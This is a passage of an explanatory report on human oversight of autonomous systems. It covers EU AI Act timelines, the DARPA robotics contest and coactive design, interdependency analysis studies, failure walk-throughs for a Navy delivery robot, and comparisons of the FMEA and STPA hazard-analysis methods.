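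Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, a human check can move a function into a less demanding category. European law treats human involvement differently. Draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), state that it "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a human overseer doesn't change the purpose or the area for which the developer intends the system. High-risk systems must have human oversight, but adding it doesn't remove the label, so there is one less reason to exaggerate what the user contributes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how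 to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for the first group of systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

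The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the Navy's delivery robots. A civilian version would probably count as machinery. The July regulation moved machinery to a separate track, where the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the civilian robot searched a crowd for the recipient's face, regulators might also treat it as remote biometric identification. Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify such a match separately before anyone acts on it, so a design with one user at the screen would need a second person.

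## What trials of the method have shown

In June 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot in disaster-response tasks. The winning team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), included several inventors of coactive design and based its whole system on that approach.

### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

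The robot was a simulated Atlas, with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. Its three tasks were to walk over mud, hills and debris; to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve; and to get into a car, drive it past obstacles and get out. Teams attempted five versions of each task over 56 hours, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. DARPA kept the versions secret beforehand and varied details such as the position of objects and the resistance of the valve. It also imposed a network delay of at least half a second.

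DARPA ranked teams on the tasks they completed, the time they took and the bandwidth they used. It limited bandwidth to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous. The IHMC team accepted a penalty for using more, because it wanted the operator to take part. Of the 26 teams that qualified, Johnson and colleagues list the top nine. These are the first four, with higher figures better in the last two columns:

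| Team | Points out of 60 | Falls | Bandwidth saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 12 | 95 | 13,813 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 | 99 | 13,545 |
| MIT | 34 | 20 | 77 | 6,829 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 | 16,171 |

The winning team was not the fastest and did not use the least bandwidth. The runner-up's robot fell as often as the winners' robot, so steadier walking is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two teams.

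The hose task shows most clearly how the analysis affected the design. The operator could easily recognise the hose on the screen, but the robot couldn't recognise it at all. The team had only nine months to prepare. It expected a recognition program to be less reliable than the operator, so it didn't write one and spent the time on other work.

The robot still needed the hose's location. The team gave the operator a virtual hose to drag into place on a three-dimensional model of the scene. As the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one on the screen, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such corrections during the five runs.

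Checking the grasp was harder because the robot's hand hid the hose from its camera, but the operator could view the model from any side and changed the viewpoint an average of 34 times per run. To position an arm, the operator dragged a virtual arm that turned green if the real one could reach that position and red if it couldn't. The virtual arm accounted for 99 percent of arm commands. The other 1 percent used an older screen for moving one joint at a time, and without that screen the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who looked only at how often the operator used each control might have removed the screen.

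The recorded script for grasping and lifting the hose failed many times when the robot played it without stopping. In the interdependency table, the robot was yellow at positioning its hand and red at verifying its own grasp, so playing the script straight through left out the operator, the only team member who could notice a bad grasp. The team built the script this way anyway and changed it only after it had failed, so the table was more useful here for explaining the problem than for avoiding it.

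The results were better once the operator could step in. The team ran 50 scripts over the five hose runs, and half finished without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused nine times to check progress and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time by trying again or using another approach.

Those recoveries were essential. Scripts succeeded 84 percent of the time, and a run used ten on average. If script failures were independent, only about 17 percent of runs (0.84^10) would have had no failed script.

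The same flexibility helped in a driving run, when the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The automatic routine for engaging reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot in its seat. The operator saw what was wrong and engaged reverse another way.

Being able to recover from a failure matters less to a safety evaluator than it did in the contest. A robot that drops a hose can usually pick it up again and loses only time, but a delivery robot that has handed a hazardous package to a stranger can't undo the mistake by trying another approach. An evaluator would want to know how many of the operator's pauses and corrections prevented a failure, but Johnson and colleagues don't give that figure.

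### What one winning team cannot prove

The teams had different programmers, operators and walking software, and the IHMC team had put a lot of effort into its walking algorithm. Its win is therefore not statistical evidence for the method, even though any one of 26 equally good teams would have had about a 4 percent chance of winning. To isolate the method's effect, DARPA would have needed several similar teams using it and several not using it.

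Johnson and colleagues also report on their own success. They concede that a creative designer could have invented the same screens without coactive design, but argue that the method has the advantage of providing a repeatable procedure and a way to judge the results. One team's experience can't show that other teams would get similar results by following it.

The change to the scripts is better evidence than the ranking, because the team, robot and task stayed the same. It supports the claim that a script is more useful when an operator can check and correct it. The comparison would be stronger if the team had counted the original script's failures.

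The IHMC team then controlled a real Atlas robot, coming second in DARPA's physical trials in December 2013 and again in the final in June 2015. In the final, its robot fell on the first day but completed all eight tasks on the second day in about 50 minutes. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 44 minutes. These results make it unlikely that the team's earlier win in 2013 was a fluke. They don't show how much of its success was due to the method rather than the people, since the same institute competed each time.

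### More autonomy without more coordination

A year before the contest, much of the same group published a controlled experiment on the idea behind the method. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) asked 24 students at Delft University of Technology to play a computer game with a software agent. The student and the agent each moved a figure through nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to deliver in a set order. They couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in.

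The agent remembered everything it had seen and never made a mistake. Each student played once at each of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the student told the agent | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each small step, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined steps, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | To find or deliver a particular colour | Where to search |
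| 4 | To achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch |

At every level of autonomy, the agent reported only that it had finished a task. Johnson and colleagues deliberately gave the student and the agent no other help with coordination. They predicted that more autonomy would reduce the student's work but make the agent harder to follow, and that at some point this difficulty would outweigh the work saved.

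The students' rankings supported the first part of the prediction. As the agent's autonomy increased, the students found it less demanding to work with but were less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were far too strong to explain by chance. Level 3 was the most popular, with fifteen students who thought the team performed best at that level and only four who chose level 4. Some explained that at level 3 they could anticipate the agent or that they still had control.

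The evidence on performance is weaker. Average completion times fell as autonomy increased, up to a point, and then rose, as predicted, but differences that large would arise about one time in five even if autonomy had no effect. Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical error, such as both players fetching the same colour, added about 30 seconds. A study would need about 450 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30-second difference between two levels of autonomy, assuming that 160 seconds is the standard deviation and that one student's runs are no more alike than different students' runs.

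Johnson and colleagues also report that 83 percent of the students were fastest at a level other than level 4. With four levels, chance alone would put 75 percent of the students in that group, which is only two students fewer.

Coordination suffered at level 4. The two players were much more likely to carry the same colour at once, and the agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often than at any other level. Students lost ten blocks by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five of these losses were at level 4 and three at level 1, where the workload was highest, but ten losses are too few to support a firm conclusion.

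Johnson and colleagues blame the errors on the difficulty of following the agent. Their design can't confirm this, because level 4 was also the only level at which the agent chose its own block. They could have separated the two explanations by adding a fifth condition in which a level 4 agent announced its choice. If the duplicated work had disappeared, the lack of information would have been the cause. The experiment also had no condition in which designers used the interdependency table, so it tests only a premise of the method.

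The trial also does not support reducing autonomy wherever possible, as the Navy would like to do. Level 1, which gave the student the most control, was the most demanding. The agent never made mistakes, so the students did not have to catch machine errors, which is the job the Navy has in mind for its operators.

### Use by other people

Later studies have adapted the table for new purposes. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) replaced its colours with ticks and crosses. For each task, the user assesses whether the person alone, the machine alone and the two together are able and willing to do it, and whether they have the permission and opportunity. The table then shows which arrangements are feasible.

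One example is making chips. The robot isn't allowed to hold a knife, so only the person can chop the potatoes. The person doesn't know how to fry and is afraid of burns, so only the robot can fry them. The person won't peel potatoes alone but will do it with the robot. The question about permission adds information about authority that the original table's colours leave out.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues tried an early version on four researchers, who worked in pairs. It required 24 judgements for each task, and the researchers found it overwhelming. The revised version requires nine, which reduces the total for a system with 15 tasks from 360 judgements to 135.

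Two firefighters and three researchers who study human-machine teams then tested the revised table in a 90-minute online session. The firefighters' department already had a robot that a colleague drove with a tablet, and the group considered how a more autonomous version could search a burning building that people couldn't enter. They had 20 minutes to fill in the table for planning a route, moving, scanning the rooms and interpreting the scans.

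The group agreed on a completed table, and four of the five participants said it would help with planning. But they had trouble with the definitions. One thought driving the robot by remote control was a joint activity, while another had described it as human support. An evaluator would face the same difficulty with the delivery robot, and the choice of category could affect how much control the software appears to have. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest dividing such a task further. For example, either the person or the robot can choose the next movement, but only the robot can make it.

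Participants also wanted criteria for choosing between feasible arrangements, and one wouldn't use the table when conditions were changing quickly. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, a respectable level of agreement between two people who sorted the participants' comments into themes. It doesn't measure whether two groups would fill in the table the same way. The session is evidence that practitioners can use the table and see value in it, but it didn't include a building search by a team designed from the table.

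In *Interdependence design principles in practice*, researchers at the Florida institute used joint activity graphs, the executable task breakdowns described earlier, to run teams of flying and ground robots in a game of capture the flag. Teams in simulation had 5 to 23 robots. Safety and space limited teams of real robots to 5 or 6. The same graph worked for every team size.

The robots adapted in several ways that their designers would otherwise have had to program separately. If the robots attacking the enemy's flag were disabled, others detected that nobody was pursuing it and took over. If two robots set out to deploy the same piece of equipment, they would negotiate and one would choose a different piece. A robot could also plan a route around an opponent that only a distant teammate had seen.

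These games show that designers can turn an interdependency analysis into working software for teams of different sizes. They don't show that teams built this way beat others, because both sides used the same graph. Because the teams consisted of robots, the games also provide little information about how well a person would supervise one.

### A robot on the stairs

The study most directly relevant to accidents took place in a warehouse. It used a combination of methods that Adriaensen, Pintelon and Patriarca (2021) had outlined in *Interdependency Analysis for Collaborative Robot Applications Through FRAM Analysis* for robots that share a workspace with people. Safety work on such robots mostly aims to keep them apart from people or to limit the force of a collision. Adriaensen and colleagues also wanted to examine whether people and robots could observe, predict and direct one another.

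The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst draws the work as a network of functions in which the output of one may be an input, a resource, a control or a precondition for another. The analyst then looks for ways ordinary variations in several functions could combine to cause harm. The network shows how tasks affect one another, which the interdependency table can hide because it lists tasks in rows. Interdependency analysis examines each exchange between a person and a machine more closely than FRAM does.

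In *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management*, Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2023) applied the combination to robots that carry goods between workers. They studied manuals and training material, interviewed six operators and five supervisors or managers, and watched the robot-assisted work for six hours.

Part of their analysis covered how a worker finds a robot that is ready for loading. The robot shows a green light, but a worker may be too far away to see it. The worker can also check a map on a monitor, read the next robot's location on the last robot's screen, or follow a supervisor's instruction to go to a busy area or a particular order. The light is a hard requirement because the worker needs it as final confirmation, and the other four are soft. A manager could use this result to tell which failures would stop the work and which would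 only slow it.

The other part concerned an accident. To prevent collisions, the robots had a stored map of permanent obstacles and a laser sensor that detected anything else in the way. None of the people interviewed could recall a robot hitting a person or an object, and all of them trusted the system. Yet one robot had driven off a staircase when nobody was nearby.

Adriaensen and colleagues traced the accident through these steps:

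1. Staff rearranged the racks but did not update the square barcodes that tell a robot where it is.
2. A worker reset a robot by holding it up to one of these codes, and the robot took its position from the old layout.
3. The robot drove towards a staircase that its map should have kept it away from.
4. The door to the stairs was open, because the warehouse was increasing ventilation during the Covid-19 pandemic.
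5. The laser sensor did not scan below the robot, so it detected neither a door nor a drop.

The worker had done the reset correctly but couldn't notice the problem, because people can't read the barcodes. In terms of the three properties, the robot's source of information wasn't observable to the person relying on it. The study proposes a code that workers can interpret. If the label also read "aisle 12", a worker in aisle 7 could see that it was wrong.

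This is a good, cheap recommendation, and an engineer who examined only the robot might have missed it. It isn't a complete remedy, because a hurried worker may not read the label. A downward-facing sensor would protect the robot even then. Adriaensen and colleagues recommend the readable code but don't test it.

The analysts also knew about the accident before they analysed it. Once an analyst knows that a robot fell down the stairs, the open door and the barcodes are obvious things to investigate, but beforehand they would have been two details among hundreds. The study shows that the combined method can explain an accident and suggest a remedy, but not that it would have found the hazard in time. It covers only selected parts of the work because, according to the study, analysing every function would have taken a large team from several disciplines.

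### What it would take to show that the method prevents accidents

The contest and the later studies are reasonable evidence that interdependency analysis can lead to useful designs. A designer can often see within a few runs that a control or a label helps. Evidence about accidents is much harder to collect because accidents are rare.

Suppose warehouses with robots average one accident a year and the analysis would halve that rate. Researchers would need to follow about 47 warehouses with the analysis and 47 without it for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. If each warehouse averaged one accident in a hundred years, they would need about 4,700 in each group. Catastrophic mishaps with weapons should be rarer still, so the Navy can't expect to learn whether the analysis reduces them by counting them.

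A smaller trial could test whether the method helps engineers find hazards. Researchers could plant 20 known hazards in one design and give it to several engineering teams. Half would use interdependency analysis and half their usual hazard analysis, with the same number of hours. If the first group found 13 hazards on average and the second 10, the method would have a measurable advantage, provided the extra three were serious and enough teams took part. The warehouse staircase would be a good hazard to plant, because a team could find it only by connecting the movement of the racks with an open door and a sensor that doesn't detect what is below it.

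## Walking through failures

The warehouse analysts traced their robot's fall down the stairs after it had happened. In a failure walk-through, an analyst imagines a failure and traces it in the same way while designers can still change the system. Nagy asks developers for a walk-through but gives no procedure for it. The requirements for observability, predictability and directability suggest one:

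1. Pick a function and state exactly what goes wrong. "The network fails" is too vague to trace, but "the network matches a stranger with a similar profile" is specific enough.
2. Trace the effect from one component to the next until it causes harm or something stops it.
3. At each step, ask who or what could notice the failure, and from what signal.
4. Work out how much time remains between that signal and the last moment at which stepping in would help.
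5. Name the control that would stop the failure, and the state in which it would leave the system.
6. If any answer is missing, change the design or record that nobody can intervene at that step. After a change, trace the failure again.

The hardest part of walking through a failure is often finding a signal that alerts the operator to it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) describes a common division of work in which the robot detects a failure, a person usually chooses the response, and both carry it out. The robot has to report the type and severity of the error, because a person who sees only a general warning can't choose well. But a network that matches the wrong person with high confidence detects no error, so it reports none. The analyst then has to find a signal that doesn't depend on the network detecting its own error.

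*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) applies similar questions to 695 reported incidents involving AI agents, comparing those at low and high levels of autonomy. It looks at what people could understand, observe, control or repair when each failure arose. Repair is a useful addition to the walk-through because people can fix some failures, such as a wrong waypoint, but not others, such as the theft of a package.

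### Failure groups and root causes

To help analysts think of failures to trace, Nagy and Miller list 12 in three groups:

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| The system makes a poor recommendation | Biased, skewed or uncertain predictions |
| People and the machine work badly together | Operators distrust the system, trust it too much, ignore it, misunderstand it or introduce errors |
| Someone attacks the system | An adversary takes control, corrupts the results, jams the system or gains access to its information |

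They also give 31 possible root causes, which they take from Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School. The causes fall into eight types:

| Type | Causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7 | Mislabelled examples |
| Data validation | 4 | Poor methods of collecting data |
| Learning algorithm | 4 | A model that fits its training data closely but does badly on new data |
| Data in operation | 3 | A type of data that the system was not designed to handle |
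| Operational complexity | 2 | Events that move too fast for the people and the machine |
| Operator trust | 4 | Overreliance |
| Operator error | 3 | An overwhelmed operator who misses a decision |
| Attack | 4 | False data from an adversary |

Nagy and Miller multiply the 31 causes by "at least 15" weapon functions to get at least 465 combinations for the Navy to assess. But their table of weapon functions, which runs from transport and storage to arming and detonation, lists only 13, which would give 403 combinations. Their delivery analysis has 15 numbered capacities, which may be where the 15 came from.

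Neither total is a good guide to the work involved. Some combinations are meaningless, such as overfitting in a storage bunker that has no model. But an accident may need two causes at once, and 31 causes form 465 pairs for a single function. At half an hour each, the pairs would take about 230 hours. An analyst should start with the functions that could cause a catastrophe and use the list of causes as prompts.

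In one of Nagy and Miller's examples, a label gives the elevation of a weapon's turning point as 1,500 feet when the correct figure is 1,500 metres. The weapon treats the ground as about 3,400 feet lower than it is and may fly into it. Nobody is likely to notice the error in flight, because 1,500 looks like an ordinary elevation. But before launch, a person could compare the label with a map, or ordinary code could reject any elevation that disagrees with a terrain database.

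In their other example, a ship's maintenance crew downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection that drops several times. The checksums, numbers used to check whether a file has arrived intact, also go missing, so the crew believes it has a good copy. The trace ends there because the crew has no signal that anything is wrong. Nagy and Miller recommend against sending new training data to deployed platforms until the Navy understands the process better, and suggest physical storage devices as a more reliable way to deliver it. Designers could also make the weapon refuse any file without a valid checksum.

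### The delivery robots, row by row

Nagy and Miller give the user of the delivery robots a screen with seven functions:

1. Take manual control of direction, speed and obstacle avoidance.
2. See what the robot is doing and change who receives the package.
3. Cancel the delivery.
4. Check the recipient visually.
5. Abort the operation.
6. Change the success threshold, which is the likelihood of success required when selecting a recipient and a way of delivering the package.
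7. Replace a machine-learning method of recognition or navigation with a conventional one.

The table that they built has 15 numbered capacities. Miller and Nagy give the same rows in their slides:

| Row | Capacity | Supporting human | Screen functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the route and its obstacles | User | 1, 7 |
| 2 | Look up the weather | User | None listed |
| 3 | Look up police intelligence | User | None listed |
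| 4 | Choose the best inputs with naive Bayes | Evaluator | 2, 3, 6 |
| 5 | Estimate probabilities and missing data with a random forest | Evaluator | 2, 3, 6 |
| 6 | Generate pairs of robots and routes | Evaluator | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 7 | Find the pairs most likely to succeed | None named | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 8 | Activate the robots | Truck driver | 1 |
| 9 | Select the lead robot | User | 1 |
| 10 | Look up the waypoints | User | 1, 2, 7 |
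| 11 | Compare progress with the plan | User | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| 12 | Adjust the robot's location | User | 1, 3, 7 |
| 13 | Recognise the recipient | User and recipient | 1, 4 |
| 14 | Check that the robots will arrive together | User | 2, 3, 5 |
| 15 | Deliver the package | Recipient | 1, 4, 7 |

For a function that uses machine learning, the evaluator asks whether each of the three groups of failure could occur and whether a person could intervene. Nagy and Miller recommend adding a column for suspected root causes.

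Row 4 covers naive Bayes, a classifier that, according to Nagy and Sivapragasam, helps the planner choose a suitable table of simulation results. It starts with how common each option is, then adjusts the odds for each piece of evidence. It is called "naive" because it treats the pieces of evidence as independent.

Suppose the planner has one table for crowded streets and another for quiet ones, and the streets are crowded 80 percent of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of crowded. A report of few pedestrians is three times as likely if the streets are quiet, so one report changes the odds to 4 to 3. If two data feeds that rely on the same traffic camera both send this report, naive Bayes counts the evidence twice. The odds become 4 to 9, and the planner chooses the table for quiet streets with 69 percent confidence.

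A user who sees the two reports and the 69 percent has no reason to object, because everything on the screen is consistent. To catch the mistake, the user would have to know that both feeds come from one camera. Nagy and Sivapragasam include a question about whether the inputs are independent, which developers could answer before the mission.

Nagy and Miller are more optimistic about what an operator could do. They reason that someone could check the statistics, rerun the algorithm or enter better data, and notice signs of an attack, so an evaluator could rate this algorithm's criticality as relatively low. But a person can respond to a failure only after recognising it, and an attacker who changes the data slightly could also produce believable results.

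The controls don't fully match the argument either. None of the seven screen functions, as described, reruns the classifier or edits its evidence. Changing the success threshold could even create a hazard, because a user in a hurry might lower it from 95 to 80 percent and accept a plan the system would otherwise have rejected.

Row 5 covers the random forest. Nagy and Miller call it a black box to evaluators, but say that techniques exist to prove its results useful. They want designers to choose the algorithm and the screen together, so that the screen can explain the algorithm's estimates.

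The street market from the earlier route example shows what such a screen would need. One common way to estimate missing data with a random forest is to find similar cases and average their values, giving more weight to cases that the trees group together more often. For a leg of the route with no data, the forest might use these three:

| Similar leg | Chance of success | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 60% |
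| B | 0.92 | 30% |
| C | 0.84 | 10% |

The weighted average is 0.93, but the market lowers the true chance to 0.80. If the screen showed only "0.93, estimated", the user would know to be careful but not why. If it also listed the three legs and their conditions, a user who knew about the market could see that none of those conditions included a market, and could reject the route before the trucks left.

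In row 13, the robot must recognise the recipient. Nagy and Miller propose that a user check the robot's identification. Human help is sensible here because a user could often tell a lookalike from the recipient. Whether the help comes in time depends on what the robot does after the match.

### From the camera to the handover

Suppose it is raining and a passer-by has a profile much like the recipient's. Going by Nagy and Sivapragasam's description of the robot, the image network, which is already steering, matches the passer-by to the recipient. It then steers the robot towards the passer-by and sends the result to the network that controls the robot's movements. The robot slows down, unsecures the package and extends its arms.

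The times below are invented. As before, they include half a second each for the picture to arrive, the command to return and the arms to halt.

| Seconds after the match | What happens | Signal to the user | Time left to decide | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The network matches a stranger 12 metres away | Picture of the match | 16.5 seconds | Cancel, or take over to get another view |
| 4 | The robot has clearly turned towards the stranger | Path on the map | 12.5 seconds | Take over or abort |
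| 12 | The robot begins to unsecure the package | Change of state on the screen | 4.5 seconds | Cancel and secure the package again |
| 14 | The arms begin to extend | Camera picture | 2.5 seconds | Stop the arms |
| 18 | The stranger can take the package | Grip sensor | None | None |

Showing the user a picture at the moment of the match gives them time to look properly, and even to move the robot to see the person's face. If the screen draws attention to the handover only when the arms move, the user has lost most of that time.

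What "cancel" does also has to change during the approach. At 4 seconds the package is secure, so the robot only needs to stop. At 13 seconds the package is loose, and stopping would leave it within reach of a thief, so the robot must first secure the package again.

The published design doesn't compare the two robots' matches. Each robot stores its own images and shares none of them. If one robot has matched a person outside the bakery while the other has matched somebody across the street, at least one of them is wrong. The robots could detect this without exchanging images. They could send each other the position of the person they had matched, and ordinary code could stop both deliveries if the positions were more than a few metres apart. This check would fail if the same lookalike fooled both networks, which is quite possible because the robots are identical.

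Finally, the passer-by might say there has been a mistake. An honest stranger would probably refuse the package, but a thief would take it.

### Problems with the published analysis

This trace shows a serious problem in row 15, where the recipient is the only supporting human. During a wrong delivery, the person in front of the robot is the stranger, so Nagy and Miller have assigned the last check on the handover to somebody who may want to steal the package.

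Rows 13 and 15 also omit the functions for cancelling the delivery and aborting the operation, although both appear in rows 11 and 14. This may be an oversight, since the screen has both functions. Still, an evaluator can't tell from the table whether these functions work once the robot has begun the handover.

Rows 4, 5 and 6 name the safety evaluator as the supporting human. Evaluators examine a system before the Navy certifies it and aren't at the screen during a mission. An evaluator might establish that the random forest usually makes good estimates but couldn't know about a street market six months later. Evaluation provides useful evidence about the algorithm, but it doesn't reduce autonomy in operation. Nagy and Miller do say that the user must approve the route and the robots, and in places they write "evaluator or user". The obvious correction is to put the user in these rows and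 then ask whether an ordinary user could understand the statistical display.

Nagy and Miller explain the colour grades of interdependency analysis, but their table doesn't include any. In 14 of the 15 numbered rows, they say that observability, predictability and directability come through the screen. A reader learns that the user has a screen for recognition and for checking the weather, but not which job the user could do well.

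Another problem is that the table covers only one division of roles. The user can replace machine-learning recognition with a conventional method, which changes who or what performs the task. If recipients entered a code, for example, the user's job would change from comparing faces to dealing with people who had forgotten the code. That arrangement needs its own columns and walk-through.

Nagy and Miller concede that a human identity check may not be feasible in other systems, and that the programme may have to accept the risk. This is a large concession for a method meant for weapons, because a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers its last 3 kilometres in 10 seconds and may have no video link to an operator. The walk-through is still worth doing then, because it shows that the programme shouldn't count on a person and has to look for an engineered safeguard.

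### Other ways to look for hazards

A walk-through starts from a failure somebody has already thought of. Engineers have several other methods for finding failures, and each reveals different ones.

A fault tree starts from the mishap and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. For a wrong delivery, one branch would require the network to accept a stranger and the user to approve the match. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) uses fault trees to study AI that helps crews defend against aircraft and missiles. It also lists safety concerns by function, system and type of failure. In one example, an enemy sends swarms of harmless drones until a system learns to treat such swarms as harmless, then sends hostile ones. The system classifies the early swarms correctly, so an analyst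 who begins with the first wrong classification misses the period when someone could have noticed the trick.

In **failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)**, engineers go through a system part by part or a process step by step, listing what could go wrong, the effect, the cause and the existing ways of detecting the failure. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) gives the usual scoring, in which engineers rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three numbers.

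Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would be good at finding mechanical failures, such as a worn latch that lets the package fall. The Navy's table leaves these out because it concentrates on AI. But FMEA multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and detection, which can rank a minor failure above a possible catastrophe. A false match might score 10, 2 and 5, which gives 100, while a scratched package might score 3, 7 and 5, which gives 105. The detection score also doesn't show whether the person who detects a failure has any way to stop it.

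Analysts use **system-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** to find unsafe control in a system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that STPA accounts for accidents in which parts of a system interact badly even though none of them has failed. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, then diagram what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they identify when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or apply it for the wrong length of time. Then they look for scenarios that could lead to each of these unsafe actions or omissions.

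Analysts also consider each controller's process model, which *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) defines as its internal beliefs about what it controls and the surroundings. An out-of-date process model could cause a wrong delivery even if no part is faulty. For example, the user might correctly approve the recipient for the second robot, but the recipient then takes the first robot's package and leaves, and a stranger steps into the same spot. The second robot then delivers its package to the stranger because the user's approval is out of date, even though neither the network nor the user made a mistake.

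FMEA could easily miss this because every part worked. The Navy's table could miss it too, since recognition and timing are in separate rows. The designers could make an approval expire after a few seconds, or as soon as the approved person leaves the frame.

*Beyond the ML Model* is a rare study that applies both FMEA and STPA to one AI system, a model that makes images for artists. An FMEA of how developers prepare the training data produced 22 failure modes. One was that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. An STPA of the same stage began with losses, such as the loss of creativity or diversity, then mapped the teams and software that control the data. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. The same person led both, so the study doesn't show which method would find more if different people led them independently.

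*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA, unlike FMEA, doesn't deal with the likelihood of failures, so an engineer who uses it needs another way to decide what to fix first. STPA may also need adapting for AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that the same step can require different considerations for a simple linear model and an opaque generative one. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method to cover how developers build a model, and reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that the extended version did. The extended version took longer, and it was almost bound to find more because it examines more control actions. On the delivery mission, it could lead an analyst to question the developers' decision to train the network on synthetic rain, which a walk-through that begins at the camera would not cover.

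**The five-step method** is the newest of these approaches and the closest to interdependency analysis. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, designed it for the early stages of a project:

1. Draw a diagram of the activity with separate lanes for the person and the machine.
2. Mark every point at which one passes something to the other.
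3. Apply a general list of failures to each of those points.
4. Adapt the failures to the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For the person, the list asks whether they use the machine's output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. For the machine, it covers six properties, which lead to questions like these about the recognition network:

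| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is a match acceptable? |
| Bias | Do the wrong matches follow a pattern, such as people in dark coats? |
| Variability | Does the same picture always give the same result? |
| Stability | Can a small change in the picture change the match? |
| Uncertainty | Does the network report how confident it is? |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually as the rain gets heavier? |

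Larwood and colleagues try the method on a hypothetical AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which planes should land. They trace what happens if a controller can't understand a recommendation in time. After a few such cases, the controller may ignore the AI altogether or accept its advice without understanding it. They also find two possible causes of the controller's difficulty: unusual data, and recommendations that keep changing in response to small changes in the input.

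The same instability could affect the delivery. If the network scores one person 0.71 and another 0.69, and the scores swap in the next picture, the marker on the user's screen would jump between the two people. After several missions, the user might start ignoring it. The usual interdependency table could obscure this problem by giving recognition a single yellow cell.

Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis for problems of this kind, so that the output changes only after the input has changed by a clear margin. For example, the network might switch to another person only if their score is at least 0.10 higher. That would steady the marker, but it could keep the robot fixed on the wrong person for longer, so the designers would have to trace that failure too.

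The five-step method comes with no fixed procedure for the tracing and no claim that its lists are complete, and it is meant to supplement established safety analysis. It also doesn't require the analyst to add up the delays, so an analyst could identify the user's check as a safeguard without finding that the user has only 2.5 seconds to make it.

These methods complement each other, and a programme with limited time should probably begin with STPA. The walk-through is better at testing a safeguard than at finding hazards, so it needs a good set of failures to start from. STPA can identify failures that arise between working parts, and the six machine properties can add failures inside the model. The analyst can then walk through the worst ones with a clock and a list of the controls the user really has.

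## Metrics that justify reducing autonomy

A walk-through can show that the delivery robot's user has 16.5 seconds to refuse a wrong match, but not how many wrong matches users will refuse. Nagy wants developers to explain how they will get metrics that "objectively support any subjective determinations to reduce autonomy", but he doesn't name any. He is more specific about training data, for which he proposes a score out of ten that compares the attributes the requirements team considers most important with those that occur most often in the data.

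Nagy asks for the function's expected success rate, which gives the machine's error rate. Two more numbers, both about the operator, are enough for a basic test.

### A basic test

For the recognition network, the three numbers are:

- e, the share of the network's match reports that identify the wrong person
- d, the chance that the user corrects such an error by refusing the match
- f, the chance that the user spoils a correct report by refusing the real recipient

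The error rate with the user in place is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the machine errors that the user misses, and the second covers the correct reports that the user spoils. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the same user improves a poor network and makes a good one worse:

| | e = 0.10 | e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without the user | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Machine errors the user misses | 0.020 | 0.004 |
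| Correct reports the user spoils | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Error rate with the user | 0.065 | 0.053 |

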